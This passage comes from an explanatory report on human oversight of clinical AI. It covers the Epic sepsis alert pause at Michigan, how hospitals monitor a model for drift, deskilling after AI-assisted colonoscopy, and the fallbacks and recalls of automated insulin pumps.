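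For many patients, a short delay would work better than a faster review. Someone who requests a renewal with a week's tablets left loses nothing if the prescription reaches the pharmacy a day later. A physician could review it during that day and cancel it before the patient took any, with the same amount of work as the phase-two review. Patients who had already run out could get theirs immediately, unless the drug was one of the dangerous ones.

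The state's strongest power is to end the pilot, which it can do at any time and for any reason. That would stop new renewals, but patients would keep the tablets they already have. Patients with a regular doctor could get their next refill there. Those without one, whom the pilot is partly meant to serve, would have to find another prescriber before their supply ran out. According to the memorandum, a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

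## The sepsis alarm that a Michigan hospital switched off

Utah has the power to end its pilot but has so far let it run. The University of Michigan's hospital used a similar power in April 2020, when it switched off the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Epic Systems sells electronic health records to much of the US hospital market, and hundreds of hospitals used its sepsis model. The model only raised alerts, and a nurse or doctor decided whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

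### A regression with fixed weights

The Epic Sepsis Model was a penalised logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input from the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

"Penalised" means that training keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support large ones, which stops the model from learning chance patterns. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic trained the model on records from three healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan's. The model scored every inpatient from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and Michigan's staff got an alert at a score of 6 or more.

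The weights of a regression, like those of a neural network, normally stay the same after training, so both kinds of model can fail when the patient population changes. Suppose that 5% of inpatients have sepsis, and that fever occurs in 60% of them and in 10% of everyone else. A patient with a fever then has a 24% chance of sepsis. If a viral outbreak raises the share of patients without sepsis who have a fever to 40%, that chance falls to 7%, but the model still gives fever the same weight.

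### Who noticed and who decided

According to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), COVID-19 changed who was in the Michigan hospital and altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model began to raise spurious alerts. Nurses noticed first. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* says they reported a rise in alerts to levels that felt "untenable". The hospital's committee for clinical AI, chaired by the physician Karandeep Singh, then stopped the alerts, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

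Neither Finlayson's letter nor the later studies mention a replacement, so staff presumably went back to recognising sepsis without an alarm. The model probably kept running in the background, since Kamran and colleagues analysed its scores for patients up to December 2020. The hospital later turned the alerts back on.

The number of false alerts is less certain than the letter implies. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals but did not check their accuracy. Between the three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and the three weeks after it, inpatient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. But alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

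The cancelled operations explain only part of that increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, spreading the original 953 alerts over the remaining 6,634 patients gives a rate of only 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts, some of which may have been justified. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so an alert might correctly warn that a patient was getting worse while suggesting the wrong disease. The committee's decision was reasonable either way, because hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis and nurses had little time to respond to 43% more of them.

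### The model before the pandemic

The pandemic did not spoil a good tool. Researchers at Michigan had been testing the model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, before the first case of COVID-19. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For every 1,000 stays, the results were as follows:

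| | Per 1,000 hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 66 |
| Patients with an alert | 181 |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 22 |
| Patients with sepsis whom the model missed | 44 |
| Patients with sepsis and an alert who had not received antibiotics in time | 5 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. About one alert in eight was right, and in most of those cases the doctors had already started antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to alerts for 38 patients to reach one whom the alert might have helped. If they had re-examined a patient every time the score passed 6, they would have made 109 assessments for each case of sepsis that developed in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

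The study's main result was an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. MedCity News (2021) and the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that the model sorted patients correctly 63% of the time, which is a different measure.

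Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Singh attributed the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. But Kamran and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% fall in deaths from sepsis.

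Kamran and colleagues tested Singh's explanation on 77,582 hospital stays. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they used only scores from before a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model was therefore no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. One likely reason is that the original model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

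Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the sepsis tool did not need FDA review and no formal system tracked its safety across the hospitals that used it.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version based on gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. Hospitals can retrain the new version on their own records. Michigan used the original model for its alerts until it switched to the new one in November 2024.

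Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new version's lowest AUROC, 0.82, was at Michigan, where 13% of its alerts were right when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In an earlier study covering 2018 and 2019, the original's alerts were right about as often but caught only a third of cases, though that study defined sepsis differently.

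The improvement does not apply to every patient. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the new version's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases were in that group. The alert burden also remains high. Staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within 12 hours.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

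### Running a model silently

A hospital can learn much of this before any nurse sees an alert. In silent deployment, the software scores current patients and stores the results without showing them to anyone. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened to the patients, and can also count how many alerts its staff would have received (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*). Under Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, a new model now runs in the background for six months before the committee decides whether to approve it for patient care.

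The hospital learns where to set the threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four systems in the 2026 validation would have needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases.

The result of a silent run also depends on how the hospital counts alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently in the Tufts hospitals around Boston, without retraining it. They found six false alerts for every true one when they took each patient's highest score, but 24 when they assessed the model hour by hour, which is closer to what a nurse experiences. They also simulated muting, in which an alert silences further alerts for eight hours. Muting reduced the hour-by-hour AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably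 because an early false alert often suppressed a later true one. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore include muting in its silent test.

Silent deployment can't show whether nurses will act on an alert or whether patients will do better. It is also difficult to use when a new model replaces an old one. The four systems could not silence both versions to compare them directly because their staff depended on the alerts.

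### What to track once the alerts are live

After launch, a hospital can track a model's inputs, its alerts and its patients' outcomes. These become available at different speeds.

| What the hospital tracks | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as average values and missing data | Same day | A new laboratory test, a changed unit or a broken data feed | Whether the predictions are worse |
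| Share of patients with an alert | Same day | A sudden change in patients or data | Whether the extra alerts are right |
| Outcomes | Days to months | Changes in accuracy | Whether treatment has altered the outcome |

Input checks take little effort and can prevent crude failures. If a laboratory starts to report lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, every value becomes nine times as large. A person reading the chart would notice the new unit, but a regression would multiply the larger number by the old weight. Finlayson and colleagues list subtler examples, such as a routine update to the health record that changes the definition of a variable. They advise hospitals to have their IT departments report any change that affects a model's inputs.

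Outcomes are the most informative of the three and the hardest to collect. No single test establishes that a patient had sepsis, so researchers infer it from orders and measurements in the record, and their results depend on the rule they use. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham system. Under three standard definitions, between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. A hospital that changes its definition during monitoring could mistake the effect for drift. Some definitions also count only patients for whom a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they miss patients with unrecognised sepsis, whom the alarm is meant to help.

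Changes in a model's accuracy are harder to detect when there are few cases. Dutta and colleagues recalculated accuracy every week for five and a half months and found no drift, but they had over 200 sepsis cases a week. Suppose a single hospital has 20 a week, or about 87 a month, and the model normally catches 60% of them. Chance alone could move the monthly figure between 44% and 76%. If the true figure fell to 45%, more than half of the monthly results would still be within that range.

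Slow drift is harder to see than the sudden drift that COVID-19 caused. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A monitoring team that compares each month only with the month before would not notice a change spread over nine years, so it also needs to compare each month with the original silent run.

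### A control chart with the 2020 figures

A control chart is a simple way to decide when a change is too large to be chance. The team calculates the average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) over a normal period, then investigates any later value more than three standard deviations from the average.

The weekly figures that Wong, Cao and colleagues published for the 24 hospitals illustrate this. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert ranged from 8.5% to 9.6%, with an average of 9.03% and a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. Setting the limits three standard deviations either side of the average puts them at 7.7% and 10.3%. A second chart could track the number of alerts, which averaged 921 a day with a standard deviation of 42, giving an upper limit of 1,047.

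| Days after first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share with an alert | Above a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% | No |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% | Share only |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% | Share only |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% | Share and number |

The chart of shares gives a signal after two weeks, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. In the chart of alert numbers, the fall in patients hid the change until the fourth week, about when the nurses' complaints led to the pause. A single hospital with 500 inpatients would have to wait longer than the group for a signal in its share, because chance variation alone would put the upper limit at about 13%. If it followed the average, its first signal would come after three weeks.

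Three standard deviations is a convention. If the weekly figures follow a bell curve, a stable model will cross a limit about once in 370 weeks, so a hospital that charts 50 models would investigate about seven false signals a year. Narrower limits would detect drift sooner but cause more false signals. Limits based on only eight weeks are rough, and a hospital should recalculate them once it has data from more weeks of normal operation.

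A signal shows that something has changed, but not whether the alerts have become less accurate. The team could first check the data feed, then read the records of recent patients with alerts. Michigan's original alerts were right 12% of the time. Suppose the committee agrees in advance to pause the alerts if no more than six of 100 patients with alerts turn out to have sepsis. If accuracy is still 12%, this rule would lead to a needless pause about 4% of the time. If accuracy has fallen to 4%, it would lead to a pause 89% of the time. At five minutes a record, the check takes about eight hours. Reading only 20 records would be quicker but much less informative, because even if accuracy had not changed, about 8% of samples that small would include no patients with sepsis.

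Besides pausing a model, Finlayson and colleagues recommend recalibrating or retraining it, depending on the cause. Michigan's committee requires a unanimous vote of the members present to endorse a new model. For a pause, it would be safer to let one senior nurse or doctor stop the alerts at once and require the full committee to restart them.

### When treatment hides a correct prediction

A sepsis alarm can appear less accurate when it helps prevent cases. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and that the model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. If clinicians don't see the alerts, 30% of them are correct and the model's sensitivity is 60%. If the hospital then turns the alerts on and early antibiotics prevent sepsis in half of the 60, only 30 of the 200 flagged patients develop it, so just 15% of alerts appear correct. Total cases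 fall to 70, and apparent sensitivity falls to 43%. A committee that looked only at these figures might switch off a tool that had prevented 30 cases of sepsis.

Live alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who would have recovered anyway, those orders may help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the false alarm is then counted as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their results, though sepsis was no more common at the four systems after the switch than before.

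The cleanest solution is to withhold the alerts from a randomly chosen group of patients and compare deaths in the two groups, but many clinicians would object to hiding a warning they believe in. Poursoltan and colleagues also suggest comparing patients just above the threshold with patients just below it. Someone who scores 6 is probably about as ill as someone who scores 5, but only the first gets an alert, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert. This method needs many patients near the threshold and provides little information about those with very high scores.

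### How many hospitals check

The best national figures on whether hospitals check their predictive models come from a survey of 2,425 US hospitals by Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. In 2023, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have run these tests.

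These figures probably overstate how much hospitals monitor their models, since a hospital that tested a model once before launch would count among the 61%. Many hospitals also seem not to act on poor results, or to have no results of their own, given how many organisations still ran Epic's original model in 2025, four years after the Michigan validation. Some do test carefully. *Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner, a US health system, validated Epic's model for six months and then limited interruptive alerts to patients at high or very high risk.

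### What a hospital loses by switching off

The Michigan hospital lost little by pausing the alert. In the validation study, about 150 patients a week had an alert, and about four of them had sepsis for which they had not received antibiotics in time. If the same held in April 2020, the alert could have helped at most about four patients a week during the pause. The number could be lower, because some doctors would have ignored the alert or soon noticed the sepsis without it.

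Switching off a more effective alarm would do more harm. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths fell after an emergency department introduced a different sepsis alarm. Its authors think nurses may have contributed by passing about 55% of the alerts on to doctors, because the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics promptly. If that department switched off its alarm during a surge, patients might die. The same number of unnecessary alerts can justify pausing one model but not another, so a committee needs to estimate how much its model helps patients as well as count the alerts.

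What a hospital loses by switching off a tool also depends on the fallback. Hospitals can do without a sepsis alarm fairly easily, because nurses still measure temperature and blood pressure and doctors still see the patients. They can also return to older scoring rules based on a few vital signs, which performed worse than Epic's new version but don't depend on a trained model. Screening services that replace human readers with software have no such backup, so they should arrange one before they introduce the software. A partial shutdown is sometimes possible too. Michigan could have raised its alert threshold or limited alerts to wards without COVID-19 patients, although nobody knew in April 2020 whether either would have worked.

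### Colonoscopy without AI

A fallback that relies on clinicians works only if they can still do the task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the difference was real, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

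The study cannot establish that the AI caused the fall, because it compared different patients in two periods and other things may have changed between them, such as the number of examinations each doctor had to do in a day. The study's own data suggest that something else did change. With AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, down from 28.4% before they had it. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. That would explain part of the fall, although the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance.

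Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 examinations. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching the screen less actively because they were used to the software's marks. That would be better, because their old habits may return in days, while a lost skill may need retraining. A trial could distinguish the two by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations right after the AI is switched off and again some weeks later.

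Later work has added little direct evidence on experienced clinicians. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) cites the Polish result as an early example of dependence, along with research suggesting that learners who use AI tools gain shallower knowledge than those who study by themselves. The problem with learners may turn out to be more serious, because doctors who have always worked with the software, unlike their experienced colleagues, have no earlier training to fall back on if they lose it.

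Michigan's staff had little chance to become dependent on the sepsis model, because it missed two in three patients with sepsis. Dependence is a greater danger with accurate tools, and losing those tools would also do the most harm.

### The comparison with aviation

Ong's group, which includes flight safety staff from Lufthansa, thinks medicine should copy what airlines do about the same problem. Autopilots made flying safer but left some pilots slow to notice faults and less able to fly by hand. In 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet crashed in San Francisco after its pilots relied on the automatic throttle to maintain their speed, not realising they had set it wrongly. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, and European rules require them to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The group proposes similar measures for clinicians, including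 a minimum amount of work without AI, simulated AI failures and unannounced periods without the software.

The comparison is persuasive on training. Airlines check whether skills have survived disuse rather than assuming they have. Doctors are rarely tested in this way after their final examinations. Ong and colleagues name Britain's diabetic eye screening programme as one of the few exceptions, because it regularly tests the people who grade its photographs.

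The comparison with aviation is weaker for practice during normal work. A pilot who lands by hand in clear weather adds very little risk for passengers, but a doctor who does a colonoscopy without AI may miss an adenoma that the software would have marked, with no benefit to the patient. Practising on recorded cases avoids this problem, at least for image-reading tasks. In the 16 hours a year that the European simulator requirement amounts to, a radiologist could read 800 stored mammograms at the 50 an hour assumed earlier, and trainers could choose how many of them showed cancer. Sepsis is harder to practise this way because recognising it depends partly on examining the patient.

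Planes also differ from hospitals in how automation fails. An automatic landing system has certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it. Nobody had set a limit on the share of COVID-19 patients beyond which the Epic Sepsis Model became unreliable, and the model could not warn staff when that happened. Ong and colleagues add that planes of the same type are alike, unlike patients, and that aviation has central bodies with the money and authority to enforce safety rules. Regulators can ground an aircraft type everywhere when it develops a fault, whereas in April 2020 each hospital had to decide for itself what to do about its sepsis alarm.

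## Automated insulin delivery, continuous dosing that a person can take over

Switching off an insulin pump stops a patient's treatment, whereas patients at the Michigan hospital kept theirs when it paused its sepsis alarm and lost only a warning. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose (sugar) from the blood into cells. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise, and after some hours acids can build up in the blood, a life-threatening condition called ketoacidosis.

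Automated insulin delivery systems, also called closed-loop systems, adjust the dose day and night without anyone approving each change. They fit the AMA's description of autonomous level III, because treatment continues unless someone intervenes.

### How the loop works

A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading to the pump every few minutes. The pump delivers a slow background flow of insulin (basal insulin) and larger single doses (boluses). In Tandem Diabetes Care pumps, Control-IQ software predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Every five minutes it raises, lowers or suspends the basal flow to keep glucose between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If it predicts a level above 180, it can add a correction bolus, at most once an hour. This bolus is 60% of the calculated dose, according to a clinicians' guide on Manuals.online. The patient still enters the carbohydrate in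 each meal and gives the bolus for it, so engineers call the system a hybrid.

Other makers set different limits, according to a July 2026 comparison of five systems by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators. Omnipod 5 gives no automatic boluses but can raise the basal flow to four times its usual rate. The MiniMed 780G can give a correction every five minutes. The iLet needs only the patient's weight to start and calculates every dose itself, although the patient still announces each meal and whether it is usual in size, larger or smaller.

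The system adjusts insulin every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so no one can review each adjustment in advance. The guide tells clinicians to analyse the past two weeks of data, which cover about 4,000 adjustments. Between these reviews, the patient oversees the system, or a parent does if the patient is a small child, but both need to sleep. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Tandem t:slim X2 Control IQ supplement* advises new users to clear their diaries for the first week or so and warns that learning how the system operates can take a few weeks.

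### What happens when the sensor goes silent

The most common reason to leave full automation is a lost sensor signal. ADCES lists what each system does next.

| System | Fallback without sensor data | How full automation returns | Can the patient choose a bolus dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | Preset basal rates after 20 minutes | By itself, when data return | Yes |
| Omnipod 5 | A steady rate set by the algorithm, after 20 minutes | By itself | Yes |
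| twiist | Preset basal rates within 30 minutes | By itself | Yes |
| MiniMed 780G | A steady rate set by the algorithm, then preset rates if the patient enters no finger-prick reading in time | After leaving automation, only once the patient enters a reading | No, only accept the pump's dose |
| iLet | Doses based on finger-prick readings for up to 72 hours, then no insulin | When the sensor reconnects | No |

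Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* adds that its preset rate cannot exceed three units an hour in this mode. People use these fallbacks regularly. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, which covers more than 9,000 people, the median user spent 94% of the time in closed loop, leaving nearly an hour and a half a day outside it.

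Patients can find ways around a missing override. ADCES warns 780G users not to enter "fake carbs" to get more insulin, and iLet users not to use meal announcements to bring down high glucose. Both practices raise the risk of hypoglycaemia, and the false announcements also disrupt the iLet algorithm's adaptation to the patient. Removing the override may therefore lead patients to enter false meals, which a clinician reading the data later would mistake for real ones.

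### Trials of closed-loop control

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led the pivotal trial of Control-IQ at seven American university centres. They randomised 168 people aged 14 to 71, giving 112 the closed-loop system and 56 a glucose sensor with a pump that did not adjust itself. The main outcome was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Over six months it rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the control group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, by 13 minutes a day.

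The benefit was largest at night. Between midnight and 6 a.m., closed-loop patients had their glucose in the target range 76% of the time, against 59% for the control group. The daytime figures were 70% and 59%. The software therefore helped most when the person overseeing it was least likely to be watching, which is a strong argument against any rule that requires a person to be awake.

The closed-loop group reported 17 adverse events and the control group reported two. Nearly all episodes of high glucose or ketones came from failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body, and one failure led to ketoacidosis. Brown and colleagues suspect that stricter reporting rules for the experimental pump explain the imbalance. Their data support this, since patients recorded high ketones on 0.07% of days with the closed loop and 0.15% without it.

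In March 2019 the trial team also suspended the automation for 33 patients after finding a software error that could stop insulin for several hours or give a wrong bolus when delivery restarted. The patients used their pumps in manual mode for a median of 14 days, until they received an update at home. The error caused no serious adverse events.

Later trials have confirmed the main result. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven randomised trials and found 11.75 percentage points more time in range with Control-IQ, but no significant fall in daytime hypoglycaemia. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a trial in children aged 2 to 6, in which time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with the closed loop and barely changed without it. Severe hypoglycaemia was equally common in both groups (2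 of 68 children with the closed loop and 1 of 34 without). One child in the closed-loop group had ketoacidosis.

### Neural networks as controllers

Researchers at the University of Virginia, where the ancestor of Control-IQ originated, have since tested a neural network as the controller. In their 2024 crossover trial, 15 adults each spent 20 hours in a hotel on the network and 20 hours on an advanced conventional algorithm, in random order. According to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024), time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the algorithm. The network needed only a sixth of the computing, which would let it run inside a small pump. The trial shows that the network can match a good controller for a day under supervision, but it was too small to rule out rare failures. Even if none of the 15 sessions on the network had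 a serious fault, the true rate could be as high as 18% of sessions.

*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a later pilot in which six adults used a smaller network at home for a week. A review of such trials, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, reports 67.7% time in range when the patients announced no meals. Of the network's small doses, 99% differed by less than 0.032 units from those of the algorithm it imitates. If the controller gives one dose every five minutes, about three a day could differ by more than that. None differed when glucose was below 70, when a mistake would be most dangerous.

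Fully automated insulin delivery has already been tested in people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, they spent 52.8% of the time in a narrower target range with the automated system and 37.7% with standard treatment. For some patients, the realistic alternative to dosing that no one reviews is therefore much worse glucose control.

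### Faults of 2025 and 2026

Several recent recalls concern pumps that stopped when they should not have. In November 2026, Newsroom America (2026) relayed an FDA notice about Tandem's Mobi pump, which can falsely signal a blocked tube. The pump then suspends insulin until the patient acknowledges the alarm and resumes delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

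Two recalls in 2025 involved the parts that alert the patient. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) explains that the Mobi's software checks the motor that makes the pump vibrate. If the software wrongly detects a fault in that motor, the pump stops delivering insulin and disconnects from the glucose sensor. In Tandem's t:slim X2, faulty speaker wiring could also stop delivery. University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* counts 59 injuries among 700 reported events. Stopping insulin while the patient sleeps is usually more dangerous than running a pump that cannot sound an alarm, even though a later blockage could go unnoticed.

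Other faults led to wrong doses. In February 2025 Tandem found that a version of its software misread glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data, according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025). The company told users to turn off the automation and continue on preset rates, which was safe because the pump itself still worked. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* (2025) describes another defect, which could trigger an unexpected correction bolus in pumps paired with one type of sensor. The defect affected 122,958 units, according to PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025).

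Sensors can also fail, and a wrong reading is harder to handle than a missing one. A pump that receives a falsely low reading withholds insulin, and its fallback for lost data does not start because data are still arriving. Omnipod 5 offers some protection by prompting the user to do a finger-prick test after a long suspension of insulin. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors showed falsely low glucose for long periods. Four of the five systems in the ADCES comparison can use the Libre 3 Plus. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide by 7 January 2026, but does not separate people whose sensor controlled a pump from those who dosed by hand. In 2024 Abbott recalled sensors that gave falsely high readings, which epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled* (2024) linked to two injuries.

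### From a false reading to a possible rescue

A falsely high reading shows why a stop button is not enough. Suppose that a patient's glucose is steady at 120 mg/dL on a basal flow of 0.8 units an hour, and that one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. For simplicity, assume that each dose acts evenly over four hours. (Real insulin starts slowly, peaks and fades.)

At midnight a faulty sensor begins to show 250. Control-IQ aims its corrections at 110, so the full correction would be (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units, and the pump gives 60% of that, about 1.7 units. This will lower glucose by 84 mg/dL over four hours, or 21 an hour. If the patient stops the pump s hours after the dose, the basal insulin also fades, and glucose at a later time t, up to four hours after the dose, is

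G(t) = 120 − 21t + 5(t − s)²

The last term is the rise caused by the missing basal insulin. It starts very small because insulin from the previous four hours is still working.

| Patient stops the pump after | Glucose at that moment | Lowest glucose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 110 | 87 |
| 1 hour | 99 | 77 |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | 92 | 70 |
| 2 hours | 78 | 56 |
| 3 hours | 57 | 41 |
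| Never | – | 36 |

Stopping the pump is enough only in the first 80 minutes. By then the patient's glucose is still a normal 92, so no symptoms wake them. The low-glucose alarm doesn't sound because it relies on the faulty sensor. If the pump is stopped only once a finger prick shows 70, glucose will still fall to about 49. The real window could be shorter, because the example leaves out the extra basal insulin and any further corrections that the false reading would cause.

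Sugar can still treat hypoglycaemia when it is too late for the stop button to help, as long as the patient is awake and able to swallow. ADCES recommends only 5 to 10 grams for mild hypoglycaemia, because the algorithm will already have reduced the insulin. If the sensor reads falsely high, the algorithm will have increased the insulin instead, and the patient may need more sugar. Exercise creates a similar problem even when the sensor works. DecenTrialz's *Exercise-Induced Hypoglycemia Prevention in Adults With Type 1 Diabetes* notes that by the time a system detects exercise, it is often too late to prevent hypoglycaemia without measures such as fast-acting carbohydrate.

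Stopping the pump then creates its own danger. If the patient stops it at 1 a.m. and goes back to sleep, glucose reaches its lowest point just after 3 and returns to 116 by 5. By then no insulin is left, so glucose rises by 40 an hour, passes 180 soon after 6:30 and keeps climbing, with a growing risk of ketoacidosis.

A failed infusion set has the same effect, even though nobody has stopped the pump. ADCES advises checking ketones and replacing the set if unexplained high glucose persists, for example above 300 for more than two hours. In this model, glucose starting at 120 takes six and a half hours to reach 300, so a patient who waited until it had been above 300 for two hours would check ketones about eight and a half hours after the insulin stopped.

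When sensor data is lost, delivering basal insulin at preset rates is a better fallback than continuing full automation or stopping insulin, because it covers the body's background needs without adding corrections based on bad data. It works only if the preset rates are suitable, the tube is clear and the pump is running.

### Suspending permission while rescue is possible

Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, propose a general rule that an AI acting on a patient repeatedly should have its permissions shrink or lapse automatically before people lose the chance to bring care back to an acceptable course. They call that remaining chance the recovery margin. It has a biological part (whether the body can still respond to correction), an operational part (whether someone can act in time) and an epistemic part (whether anyone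 has reliable enough information to see the problem). The permissions shrink or lapse at a "reauthorization boundary" and stay restricted until a person renews them, while monitoring and other essential functions continue.

The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors monitor with periodic blood tests. Insulin is a harder test because the margin can be little more than an hour. The model above supports the proposal's central idea that the boundary has to come well before visible harm. It also supports Liu and Liu's distinction between reversing an action and recovering from it, since nobody can take back 1.7 units of insulin but a patient who eats in time can recover.

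The epistemic part is weak. Liu and Liu want a supervisory program outside the AI's planning to trigger the boundary, but if that program reads the same faulty sensor, it will find nothing wrong. They acknowledge that separate programs can fail for the same reason. A relative who follows the sensor readings on a phone has the same problem. A finger-prick test doesn't rely on the sensor, but Brown's closed-loop patients took a median of 0.21 a day, or about one every five days. A simple plausibility check could catch a jump from 120 to 250 in five minutes, far faster than blood glucose normally changes, but it would miss a sensor that drifted upwards over several hours.

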